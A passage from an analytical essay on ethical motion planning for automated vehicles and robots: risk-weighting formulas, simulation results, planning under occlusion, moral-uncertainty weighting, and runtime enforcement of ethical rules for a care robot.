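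$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

The same person now contributes 0.5*R* − 0.3*R* = 0.2*R*, which always rises with the danger. But the correction applies only to the average and responsibility terms, so the equality term can still reward the planner for adding risk.

### Levelling down

In the example of the car, the cyclist and the approaching lorry, the planner might have three paths. On path C, the car passes close to the cyclist and stays well away from the lorry. On path B, it gives the cyclist more room and moves nearer to the lorry. On path D, it passes the cyclist as closely as on C, then swings out towards the lorry for no reason. The numbers below are invented, and the cost function is the average risk plus the difference, each with a weight of 1.

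| Path | Risk (car, cyclist) | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (0.0005, 0.012) | 0.00625 | 0.0115 | 0.01775 |
| B | (0.008, 0.009) | 0.0085 | 0.001 | 0.0095 |
| D | (0.012, 0.012) | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |

The planner selects B, although B's total risk is 0.017 and C's is only 0.0125. Compared with C, B makes the risk to the person in the car sixteen times as large in order to cut the cyclist's by a quarter. That choice can be defended, because on path C the cyclist bears 24 times the risk of the person in the car, who is protected by its steel body and chose to overtake.

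Path D also beats C, but it is much harder to defend because the cyclist is no safer than on C and the passenger is in far more danger. If B were blocked, for example by a parked van, the planner would choose D. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A principle that values equality for its own sake treats making the better-off worse off as an improvement in at least one respect, even when nobody gains.

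An egalitarian can answer that D is better than C in one respect and still worse overall, because equality is only one of the things that matter. The planner can reflect this answer only if its weight on equality is low enough. Raising the lowest of *n* risks by a small amount *δ* adds *δ*/*n* to the average and reduces the equality cost by 2*δ*/*n*. Levelling down therefore lowers the total cost whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk, however many people are involved. Equal weights put the planner well above this threshold.

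The dissertation's main test used weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst harm, which Geisslinger took from an online survey of 247 people. Counting only the first two terms, the weighted total is 0.00463 for B, 0.00469 for C and 0.00636 for D. B still has the lowest total, by a very small margin, and D has the highest. The worst-harm term may also count against D, since a crash with a lorry could injure the passenger more badly than anything on path C could injure the cyclist. If the cyclist's possible injury is the worst harm on both paths, this term makes no difference.

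A simpler fix would be to discard any path that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody before the planner compares the rest. This removes D, but not a similar path such as (0.0119, 0.0119), which lowers the cyclist's risk by less than 1% compared with C and makes the car's nearly 24 times as large. With equal weights, that path would still beat C easily.

The more thorough reply is to stop scoring differences and give extra weight to high risks. If the planner added up the cubes of the risks, it would rank B first and D last, at any weight, because adding to anyone's risk always raises the sum. This keeps most of the appeal of equality here, which is concern for the person in the most danger. Choosing the exponent still requires a judgement about how much the passenger should give up for the cyclist. With squares instead of cubes, C ranks slightly ahead of B.

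The published criticism of the planner, Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), concerns the principles more generally. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues summarise it in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) as the objection that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in some situations. Paths B and C are an example, since average risk favours C and equality favours B. Geisslinger would presumably accept this, having combined the principles because they conflict. But although a weighted sum resolves each conflict numerically, it can't show that the result is fair.

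### The test in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems on city streets, country roads and motorways in several countries. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. They are so hard that the winning programs in a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. Crashes were therefore much more common in the test than on real roads.

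The comparison included a selfish planner, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not calculate risk. In the 2022 preprint, the ethical planner weighted all its principles equally. Geisslinger and colleagues examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users and found that the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. The difference was smaller in the crashes, where total harm to other road users was similar under both planners.

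The dissertation repeats the comparison with the survey weights and adds planners that each follow a single principle. The table gives the total harm from all the crashes. The figures for people in other vehicles are the harm to all other road users minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
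| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the reduction in total harm came from calculating risk at all. The selfish planner cut total harm by 46% and more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. This is because a car that avoids a crash to protect itself usually protects the other party too. The ethical planner reduced total harm by only 2% compared with the selfish planner, but halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists again.

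Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable people to the automated car, but the table suggests that some of the risk also moved to other vehicles. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91, and added 0.51 to its own car and 1.07 to other vehicles. So about two-thirds of the added harm fell on people who had not chosen to ride in an automated car. That may still be fair, since drivers of other cars also bring danger into traffic, but it differs from shifting the risk only to the automated car's own passengers.

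The single-principle results suggest that equality contributed little to the ethical planner at its low survey weight. Minimizing average risk alone protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the ethical planner did (1.58 against 1.50) and produced the lowest total harm. Equality alone protected them best, but compared with the average-risk planner, it reduced their harm by 0.69 and increased harm to its own car by 5.42. This is what one would expect from a planner that allows levelling down, though the totals can't show whether individual choices looked like path D. The worst-harm planner, which is supposed to favour whoever is worst off, did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. It ignores probability, so it will choose a likely crash over a tiny chance of a slightly worse one.

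These comparisons rest on few crashes. One crash can add as much as 1 to a total, so a few crashes could account for a difference of 1.91. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the small amount of crash data as one reason their harm and risk results differ.

The maximum acceptable risk affected total harm more than the choice between a selfish and an ethical distribution did. With a maximum of 10⁻⁵, the ethical planner's total fell from 15.21 to 12.00, and each group's share of the harm stayed about the same. With a stricter maximum of 10⁻⁶, the total was slightly higher, at 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulation, in which a car that slowed down for safety could be hit by traffic that did not slow down.

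The other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the car did, as in a replay of recorded traffic. Each planner therefore faced identical traffic, which makes the results easy to compare. But this design could not usefully test the responsibility principle, because the automated car was always the only one able to avoid a crash. There are therefore no results to support the part of the formula that gives less weight to the safety of people who break rules, which is probably the most contentious part.

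The planner's probabilities also account only for errors in predicting other people's movements. They leave out errors in detecting people, locating the car and following the chosen path, and the simulated car followed its path perfectly. The predictions put somewhat too little probability on the road itself, because their bell-shaped spreads extend beyond its edge, where a vehicle is unlikely to go. Geisslinger acknowledges that this makes the planner underestimate collisions.

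Speed was another obstacle. The prototype ran on one core of a laptop processor and took about 2.7 milliseconds per path, including 1.6 milliseconds to assess risk and responsibility. At that rate, 100 paths take 270 milliseconds, but the planner is meant to choose a new path every 100 milliseconds. Nearly all the extra time went on estimating collisions and harm, rather than on the ethical formulas. Geisslinger expects faster code and parallel processing to solve the problem. TUM announced plans in *Autonomous driving* (2023) to try the software on its research vehicle, EDGAR, and the dissertation still listed that as future work.

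### Risk from the other driver's position

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the automated car's position. For example, the automated car might overtake a slower car through that car's blind spot and then pull in front. The automated car's sensors have tracked the slower car throughout, so it can be fairly sure that the manoeuvre is safe. The slower car's driver, however, has only just noticed the automated car and has little idea what it will do next.

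The objection is partly unfair, because the Munich harm formula does give different results for the two parties to a crash, depending on their masses and protection. But the planner uses a single collision probability for both, based on the information available to the automated car, and doesn't account for how predictable the car is to others.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that estimates both kinds of uncertainty and can minimize the risk estimated from the car's perspective, the risk estimated from other road users' perspective, or the average of the two. They ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios. Minimizing the average, rather than only the risk from the car's perspective, raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Using only the others' perspective gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk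 on the car. In one merging scenario, the planner took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict the car well, and waited for a wider one when they could not.

This planner shifted risk towards the car without an equality term, which supports the case for counting everyone's risk properly before adding a separate reward for equal shares. But the evidence is limited. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high, because good models of how people predict automated cars don't yet exist. The percentages describe risk as the planner calculated it, and the other traffic again did not react.

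### A planner that learns from the same costs

The Munich planner uses its formulas to calculate a penalty for every candidate path while the car is driving. Li and Okhrin instead used penalties from the same formulas to train their planner, EthicAR, by reinforcement learning, and it then chose its manoeuvres directly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward.

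A neural network with a memory of recent events observes the car, its route, the eight nearest vehicles and up to four pedestrians or cyclists. It chooses a sideways position, a target speed and the time in which to reach them. Conventional software then draws a smooth path and steers along it. The reward covers ordinary driving goals such as speed, progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. Ethical risk enters separately, as a limit:

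$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)\le\eta$$

Here *π* is the driving policy, *J* is its expected reward, *D* is its expected cumulative ethical cost, and *η* is the upper limit on *D*. The cost combines average risk, equality and worst harm with equal weights, and leaves out responsibility. Those weights are in the range where levelling down lowers the cost. The limit makes this less of a problem than it would be in the Munich planner, because a policy that already meets the limit gains nothing from lowering its cost further. But the limit applies to the expected total, so unlike the Munich maximum it doesn't rule out any particular dangerous path.

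Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, and early in training the ethical cost was nearly always close to zero. Li and Okhrin therefore made the program replay more often the stored experiences where its forecast of reward or cost had been most wrong, so that it trained repeatedly on the rare dangerous moments.

They trained the planner in a simulator on 1,300 real scenarios from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. A standard version learned from the driving reward alone. Other versions lacked the memory, the selective replay or the separate limit. Most came in both an ethical form and a selfish one that counted only the car's own risk. With the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risks were as follows.

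| Version | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Ethical, no selective replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Ethical, no memory | 0.046 | 0.213 |

As in Munich, the selfish version was already far safer for others than the standard one. The ethical version was even safer for others and also safer for its own passengers, so on average there was no sign of levelling down. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car. Their results support this at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the selfish version had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 against 0.031. The difference between the two versions in risk to others is also small compared with the variation in the results, which was about 0.07 for each version at the strictest limit.

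The program's learning method mattered at least as much as the costs it learned from. Without memory, the ethical version put more risk on others than its selfish counterpart (0.213 against 0.158). Only the full version met the ethical limit during training.

In one test scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with congestion in the opposite lane. The standard version and the versions without memory or selective replay tried to squeeze past the cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another scenario, a second car turned right into the test car's path at a junction. EthicAR gave way although it had priority, and the standard version crashed.

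The risk estimates behind these results are cruder than the Munich ones. Li and Okhrin first check whether the outlines of the car and another road user overlap at their predicted positions. If they don't, the collision probability is zero, so a path that clears a cyclist's predicted position by a few centimetres counts as free of risk, even though the cyclist might easily wobble. For cyclists and pedestrians, the predicted path was the one the person actually took, with some random noise added. A car on the road could not know that path in advance. Li and Okhrin name proper prediction for these groups as a next step.

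EthicAR was not tested against the Munich planner, and their risk figures are not comparable because the probabilities were calculated differently. As a learned planner, EthicAR has the practical advantage of not having to list paths and assess the risk of each one separately, which took most of the Munich prototype's time. But when the Munich planner makes a bad choice, an investigator can print the cost function's values for every path it considered and see which term decided the choice. EthicAR's network produces no such list, so the investigator would have to rerun the situation with small changes to find out what the policy had responded to.

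## Deciding in time with uncertain facts and disputed values

The Munich planner and EthicAR calculate the risk only to road users whom the sensors have already detected. They leave out someone hidden behind a parked van, who may be the person in the most danger on a crowded street. A planner usually has to act on what might be there before it can find out.

### The person who may be behind the van

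Engineers often describe this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the situation changes step by step and the planner can observe only part of it. The planner therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. The designer specifies the available actions, how each action changes the state, what the sensors would report in each state, and a reward. The solution is a policy. *PORCA* (2018), a paper on driving among pedestrians, defines a policy as a mapping from beliefs to actions, and planning as the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

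After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the planner replaces its belief *b* with

$$b'(s')\propto O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

where *T* is the probability that the action turns state *s* into *s′*, and *O* is the probability of getting that observation in the new state. In other words, the planner predicts how things have moved, then gives more weight to the states that make its observation likely.

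An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose someone is about to step out in 1 of every 25,000 passes of a parked van. Driving on at full speed adds no delay but hits anyone who steps out. Crawling past adds six seconds and rules out a collision. The car can also slow briefly and move over, which adds one second and gives it a 75% chance of seeing anyone who is there. Assume a collision counts as much as 100,000 seconds of delay, or about 28 hours.

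Driving on has an expected loss of 100,000 ÷ 25,000 = 4 seconds, and crawling loses 6 seconds. If the car looks and detects nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to about 1 in 100,000, so the expected loss from driving on falls to 1 second. Adding the 1 second spent looking gives a total of about 2 seconds, the lowest of the three. A planner that didn't account for what it might learn by looking would assign no benefit to the brief slowdown and would drive on.

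The result depends on how bad we consider a collision to be. If it counts as worse than 500,000 seconds of delay, which is just under six days, the car's best option is to crawl past every van. Most people would say that hitting a pedestrian is worse than six days of delay, but few of them crawl past every van when they drive.

### Beliefs in working planners

Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, built a planner of this kind with about 1.5 million possible states. It made a decision every 0.2 seconds. When an obstacle blocked the car's view, the planner assigned equal probability to every place where a pedestrian might be, which was enough to make the car slow down. A separate emergency brake took over when a collision was otherwise unavoidable. With full braking and the delays assumed in the paper, a car needs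 about 15 metres to stop from 50 km/h and less than 7 metres from 30 km/h.

When the planner assigned a higher probability to a hidden pedestrian, it drove more slowly and made fewer emergency stops. Schratter and colleagues therefore supplemented the European crash-avoidance scenarios with a test that had an obstacle but no pedestrian. Without such a test, a car that drove far too cautiously could get a perfect score.

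To keep the calculation manageable, their method assumed that everything would become visible after one step. Under this assumption, a planner gains nothing by acting to get a better view, because the missing information will arrive anyway. Theirs slowed down because someone might be there, and any better view was a side effect. A planner without this assumption can also slow down to gather information. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes a planner that handled uncertainty about whether a pedestrian meant to cross, and gathered information about this when it was worth having.

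*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes a planner that directly rewards manoeuvres for reducing uncertainty, as well as for making progress and avoiding collisions. The planner uses 100 weighted guesses to represent where a hidden pedestrian might be. At first, many of these guesses had the pedestrian walking into view within a few seconds, so the planner discarded them when nobody appeared. In one run, its estimated probability of a pedestrian fell to zero while the view was still blocked, and the car accelerated and hit the person. Chen and colleagues fixed this by returning each guessed pedestrian to its starting point until the car had seen that spot.

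They then varied the planner's initial belief that a pedestrian was there and averaged the results over 600 simulated runs.

| Initial belief | Runs with a collision | Average time of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

A simpler planner that always slowed to a fixed speed near the obstacle crashed in 41.3% of runs. Planning took 17.69 milliseconds per step, which was fast enough. But all five test scenarios contained a pedestrian, usually one who moved unpredictably, such as by sprinting or turning back. A high initial belief that a pedestrian was hidden was therefore bound to do well, and the tests didn't measure how much time it would waste at vans with nobody behind them. Chen and colleagues suggest that software that interprets the whole scene could set this belief, for example by raising it for a bus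 stopped at a crossing.

### Planning for whatever is hidden

Planners that rely on samples can miss rare events. If the chance of a pedestrian is 1 in 25,000 and the planner draws 100 samples in proportion to their probability, 99.6% of the time none of them will include a pedestrian. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) make this objection to sampling methods in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, and they don't use probabilities for hidden road users. Their planner chooses the best path assuming nobody will emerge, but it takes a path only if the car could still stop safely whatever emerged.

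Researchers simulated a car approaching the top of a hill at 14 metres per second, with its view shrinking from 50 metres to 15. A planner that considered only visible objects could not stop for a stationary vehicle just over the top. With a separate safety filter added to that planner, the car braked hard after about two seconds, even when the road was clear, then sped up until the filter intervened again. The researchers' own planner, which also accounted for hidden road users, slowed the car early and smoothly. Its safety guarantee assumes that the car perceives everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users obey traffic rules, which a child running into the road may not do.

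A driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl had got out of a car in a queue and was hidden by the large SUV stopped ahead of it before she moved quickly into the road.

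Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison seems to cover only the reaction after she appeared. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

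A rough calculation suggests that driving 2 mph slower on the approach might have prevented the collision. Braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, here at least 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is 225, the same braking would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph before it reached her. The calculation assumes steady braking and ignores that a slower car would have arrived slightly later.

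### Average harm or the worst cases

Once a person has appeared, the planner may have only a few bad options left. Suppose braking has a 0.5 probability of bumping someone at low speed, a harm of 0.02, while swerving has a 0.008 probability of hitting a motorcyclist head-on, a harm of 1. The planner can compare the options by their average harm across all outcomes (the expected value) or across only the worst 5% (conditional value at risk).

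| | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.008 × 1 = 0.008 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.02 | 0.008 ÷ 0.05 = 0.16 |

Swerving is better on expected value. Braking is much better on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, because almost a sixth of those outcomes for swerving have a harm of 1, while braking never causes harm above 0.02.

The case for using expected value is that fleets face many emergencies. Over 1,000 emergencies like this one, braking would cause a total harm of 10 and swerving would cause 8. If the harm scale is right, preferring braking means accepting more injury overall.

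But this lets fifty minor injuries outweigh one of the most severe kind, which many people would reject. The probabilities of rare disasters are also the least reliable. If the true chance of hitting the motorcyclist were 0.011 instead of 0.008, expected value would favour braking as well. The worst-case average favours braking unless that chance is below 0.001, so only a much larger error would change the result.

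The worst-case average leaves out everything outside the tail, so a 5% chance of harm 0.02 gets the same score as a certainty of harm 0.02. The 5% figure is also a choice. In this example, braking wins for any tail smaller than 40%, and swerving for any larger one.

The result also depends on what the harm scale measures. In the Munich formula, harm is the probability of a serious injury. Under that definition, braking causes a serious injury 1% of the time and swerving 0.8%. The average of the worst 5% is then 0.2 for braking and 0.16 for swerving, so both measures favour swerving. An engineer who put the Munich harm values into a worst-case measure without noticing that they are probabilities could get the wrong answer.

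### When caution stops a robot altogether

A cautious planner can run out of acceptable moves. For example, a delivery robot might have to cross a station hall among 20 people, each with a 2% chance of stepping into its path. The chance that at least one of them will do so is 33%. If the robot is allowed to move only when that chance is 10% or less, it stays where it is, and it keeps staying there as long as the crowd remains much the same. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

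Uncertainty about where people will go makes it harder for a robot to find a safe path through a crowd. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second could be 2.8 metres away in any direction after two seconds, so a few people's possible positions can cover the whole floor. Better forecasts help, but a dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot, even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk in its absence. People get through such crowds because others make room for them.

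Programming robots to expect the same courtesy is probably the best remedy. But Ullrich and colleagues found that software that predicts others will respond drives more aggressively. A robot that relies on people to step aside puts some of the risk on anyone who is slow or hasn't noticed it. It could instead edge forward and watch how people react, which is another way of slowing down to learn more.

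Standing still isn't always safe. A stopped robot can block a wheelchair user's way off a crossing. In Geisslinger's simulations, total harm rose slightly when the limit on acceptable risk became stricter.

### The robot that had to choose whom to save

A robot can also lose time by changing its decision. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a small wheeled robot that simulated the consequences of its possible actions before choosing one. A second robot, standing in for a human, drove straight towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that it could not detect.

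Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves for the first robot, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to both robots. If the "human" was equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chose a move safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the move least dangerous for the human, even if that meant risking a collision. When there was one human to protect, the robot succeeded in every run by driving close enough to make the other robot turn away.

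The researchers then added a second "human", at the same distance from the hole. Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved neither | 14 |

Winfield writes that in the 14 failures there was clearly time to save one. The robot would start towards one human, then turn towards the other, and reach neither. It kept no memory of its previous choice, so every half second it chose again between two almost equal emergencies. Its successes depended partly on luck. Small differences in starting positions and times sometimes led the robot to detect one human's danger first, and it was already on its way before it detected the other's.

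Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should write it. It is reasonable to leave the question of whom to save to ethicists, but the robot's designers didn't need an ethical theory to know that saving either was better than saving neither. The robot could have picked one at random and stuck with that choice unless the other became clearly better. Such a rule needs a margin for "clearly better". If it is too small, the robot still wavers, and if it is too large, the robot keeps chasing someone who has already turned away from the danger.

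The counts come from one layout, which the researchers made as evenly balanced as possible. A motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the hole was programmed into the simulation. The 14 failures are therefore weak evidence of how often robots would waver elsewhere, but they show that a planner can weigh the outcomes correctly at every step and still fail because it never commits to one.

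### When the doubt is about right and wrong

Handing the choice to ethicists doesn't settle it, because ethicists disagree. One proposal treats moral theories much as a POMDP treats possible states. The designer assigns a confidence *c*ᵢ to each theory, finds the score *v*ᵢ that each theory gives an action, and picks the action with the highest weighted total:

$$V(a)=\sum_i c_i\,v_i(a)$$

Suppose a car is about to hit three people and could swerve into one bystander instead. The designer has 60% confidence in a theory that counts casualties and 40% in a theory that forbids redirecting danger onto someone uninvolved. The first theory scores staying on course at −3 and swerving at −1. The second scores staying at 0 and swerving at −*k*. Weighted by confidence, the totals are −1.8 for staying and −0.6 − 0.4*k* for swerving, so the car should swerve if *k* is less than 3 and stay if it is more.

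Neither theory can supply *k*, because there is no way to convert between the casualties that one measures and the wrongs that the other measures. A designer who picks a value for *k* is therefore deciding the case, even though the answer appears to be calculated.

An obvious repair is to rescale each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Swerving then scores 0.6 in total and staying scores 0.4. Now add a third option, swerving into a crowd of ten. The difference between one casualty and three is small relative to the new range, so staying scores 0.78 under the casualty theory instead of 0. Under the other theory, staying still scores 1 and both ways of swerving score 0. Staying now totals 0.87 and the original swerve 0.6, so adding an option that no one would choose has reversed the decision. This is a serious problem for planners, which routinely generate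 terrible candidate paths.

The designer could avoid comparing scales by following only the theory they have the most confidence in. But if they had 51% confidence in one theory and 49% in another, they would ignore the second completely, even when an action would be gravely wrong under it.

### Who sets the weights

These difficulties make it natural to ask who should choose the weights, rather than which formula is correct. The Munich planner can run with many sets of weights, and its formulas don't determine which is right.

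Public agreement is the most justifiable way to settle disputed values when strangers bear the risk. A legislature or regulator can consult pedestrians as well as car owners, apply one rule to every manufacturer and change it later. But a majority may want something unfair. Players of the Moral Machine preferred to spare the young, and the German rules forbid acting on that preference. Laws are also much less detailed than a car's planning software. A parliament might agree that cars should protect cyclists, but it is unlikely to set the exponent in the software's cost function.

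Leaving the choice to users works better when they bear the consequences, as when a patient decides how often a care robot should offer medicine. Chen and colleagues' planner has caution settings, which they suggest manufacturers could use to create driving profiles that reflect safety requirements and user preferences. When a car passes a van, such a profile would let the passenger choose how much risk to impose on the person behind the van. A legal minimum level of caution would limit that risk, but someone would still have to decide what the minimum should be.

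In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose that a system follow fixed legal and safety rules but negotiate other trade-offs, while it runs, with the people they affect. For example, a drone that monitors the environment collects better data if it flies more often, but more flights disturb wildlife and intrude on the privacy of people nearby. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, so Autili and colleagues argue that designers should specify how the drone gathers and revises preferences instead of fixing those preferences in advance. The drone would also keep records so that auditors could check its decisions.

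They present this as a research agenda and have not built or tested a system. They leave open who takes part, how to represent those who can't, and how to keep participants from manipulating the outcome. These gaps are large. Wildlife can't negotiate, for example, and a conservation agency that speaks for it may have its own interests. Negotiation also takes time. Residents and a drone operator could agree on next month's flight paths, but nobody can consult a pedestrian in the half second before a crash. Negotiation could still set weights beforehand for the planner to use in an emergency, though it would then be much like public agreement on a smaller scale.

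### Can the data supply the weights?

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, want to test military systems in far more simulated situations than people could judge individually. Humans would design and approve the ethical measures beforehand. The software would then weight each measure according to how it varied in the simulations, without asking anyone, and a commander would choose among the final options.

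Their simplest formula starts with the variance σ² of attribute *r* under each option *m*, which measures how much the attribute's score changes from one simulated situation to another. It converts the variances into shares, calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and scales the results so that the weights add up to 1:

$$p_{m,r}=\frac{\sigma^2_{m,r}}{\sum_i\sigma^2_{i,r}},\qquad E_r=-\sum_m p_{m,r}\log p_{m,r},\qquad w_r=\frac{E_r}{\sum_j E_j}$$

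A second formula gives more weight to an attribute when its pattern of variance differs from what a human expert expected. A third formula compares each attribute's entropy with the entropy of the other attributes.

Akay and colleagues tried all three formulas on invented data for an autonomous weapon. The attributes were force protection, which stands for military advantage, and proportionality, the legal principle that harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to that advantage. The weapon averaged 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality in one scenario, and 8 and 10 in a more ethically complex one. The formulas were supposed to show in which scenario it was better to use the weapon.

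| Formula | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Preferred scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | First |
| Difference from expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | Second |
| Difference from other attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | First |

So the choice of formula reversed the ranking, and the data give no basis for choosing a formula. The even split in the last row is also not evidence about this weapon, because with two attributes that formula gives both of them *E*₁ + *E*₂ − 1, and the weights are equal whatever the simulation results.

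The deeper problem is the assumption that an attribute matters more when it varies more. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties stay high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision and should get less weight. An attribute with the same value for every option can't help to rank them, but its weight then makes no difference to the ranking, so there is no reason to lower it. If every option kills many people, a commander should probably reject them all, and a low weight on casualties would make that harder to notice.

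The entropy formula doesn't even follow this reasoning. It uses only each option's share of an attribute's total variance, so multiplying all the variances by a thousand leaves the attribute's weight unchanged. It gives an attribute the most weight when the variance is the same for every option, although Akay and colleagues say that such an attribute should not get a high weight. If one strike kills 20 civilians, give or take one, and another never kills any, all the variance belongs to the first strike. The entropy is then zero and civilian deaths get no weight, even though they are the most important difference between the two strikes.

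Akay and colleagues acknowledge that their weights differ from importance as people judge it. They assume that humans have already expressed importance through the range of each approved measure. If so, multiplying the measures by new weights partly undoes the humans' work. Variation would be more useful as a guide to testing, since an attribute that varies widely between situations probably needs more simulation runs before anyone relies on its average.

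They also propose a higher-stakes use, in which an autonomous weapon would run the simulations itself, derive the weights and decide whether to fire. No commander would review the options. Under the formula that uses an expert's expectations, the weapon would give no weight to proportionality if the expert had exactly predicted the pattern of variance in proportionality.

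## Ethical rules checked while the system runs

When a system weighs values against each other, it can give one of them almost no weight. To prevent this, designers can write that value as a rule and have a separate program enforce it. The program monitors the system as it runs and changes any action that would break the rule. Engineers call this runtime enforcement.

Most rules that people would accept have exceptions. A care robot should open the curtains when its user asks, but probably not while the user is undressed. Researchers who work on such robots therefore write rules in the fixed form "when A happens, do B, unless C is true, in which case do D." The rules are close enough to ordinary English for lawyers and ethicists to read and correct.

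In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. The robot leads exercise sessions, delivers meals and calls staff when necessary.

### Which exception wins

One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising. By default, the robot waits one minute and shows the next exercise. Three exceptions follow, in this order:

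1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to go on.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Several exceptions can be true at once, so the rule needs a way to pick one. De Sanctis and colleagues use a method from Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. The program goes down the list, stops at the first exception that is false, and carries out the action just before it. If *C*₀ is the trigger, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the exceptions, and *O*ᵢ is the action attached to each, then

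$$C_0\land C_1\land\dots\land C_i\land\lnot C_{i+1}\;\rightarrow\;O_i$$

If every exception is true, the last action applies.

Troquard and colleagues developed this reading with the rule about curtains. The robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed. It then keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The order works well here because distress matters only if the user is undressed. Otherwise the robot would open the curtains anyway.

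Pain during exercise matters whatever the patient has done before, but under the formula the robot considers it only if the patient did too few repetitions and has already been encouraged. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) instead apply the outermost true exception, which in this list is the last true one, even if earlier exceptions are false. The two readings often, but not always, give the same result.

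| Patient who has stopped | Stop at the first false exception | Last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|
| Too few repetitions, not yet encouraged | Encourage | Encourage |
| Too few, already encouraged | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Too few, already encouraged, in pain | Alert the nurse | Alert the nurse |
| Too few, not yet encouraged, in pain | Encourage | Alert the nurse |
| All repetitions done, in pain | Next exercise | Alert the nurse |
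| All done after encouragement, no pain | Next exercise | Ask the patient |

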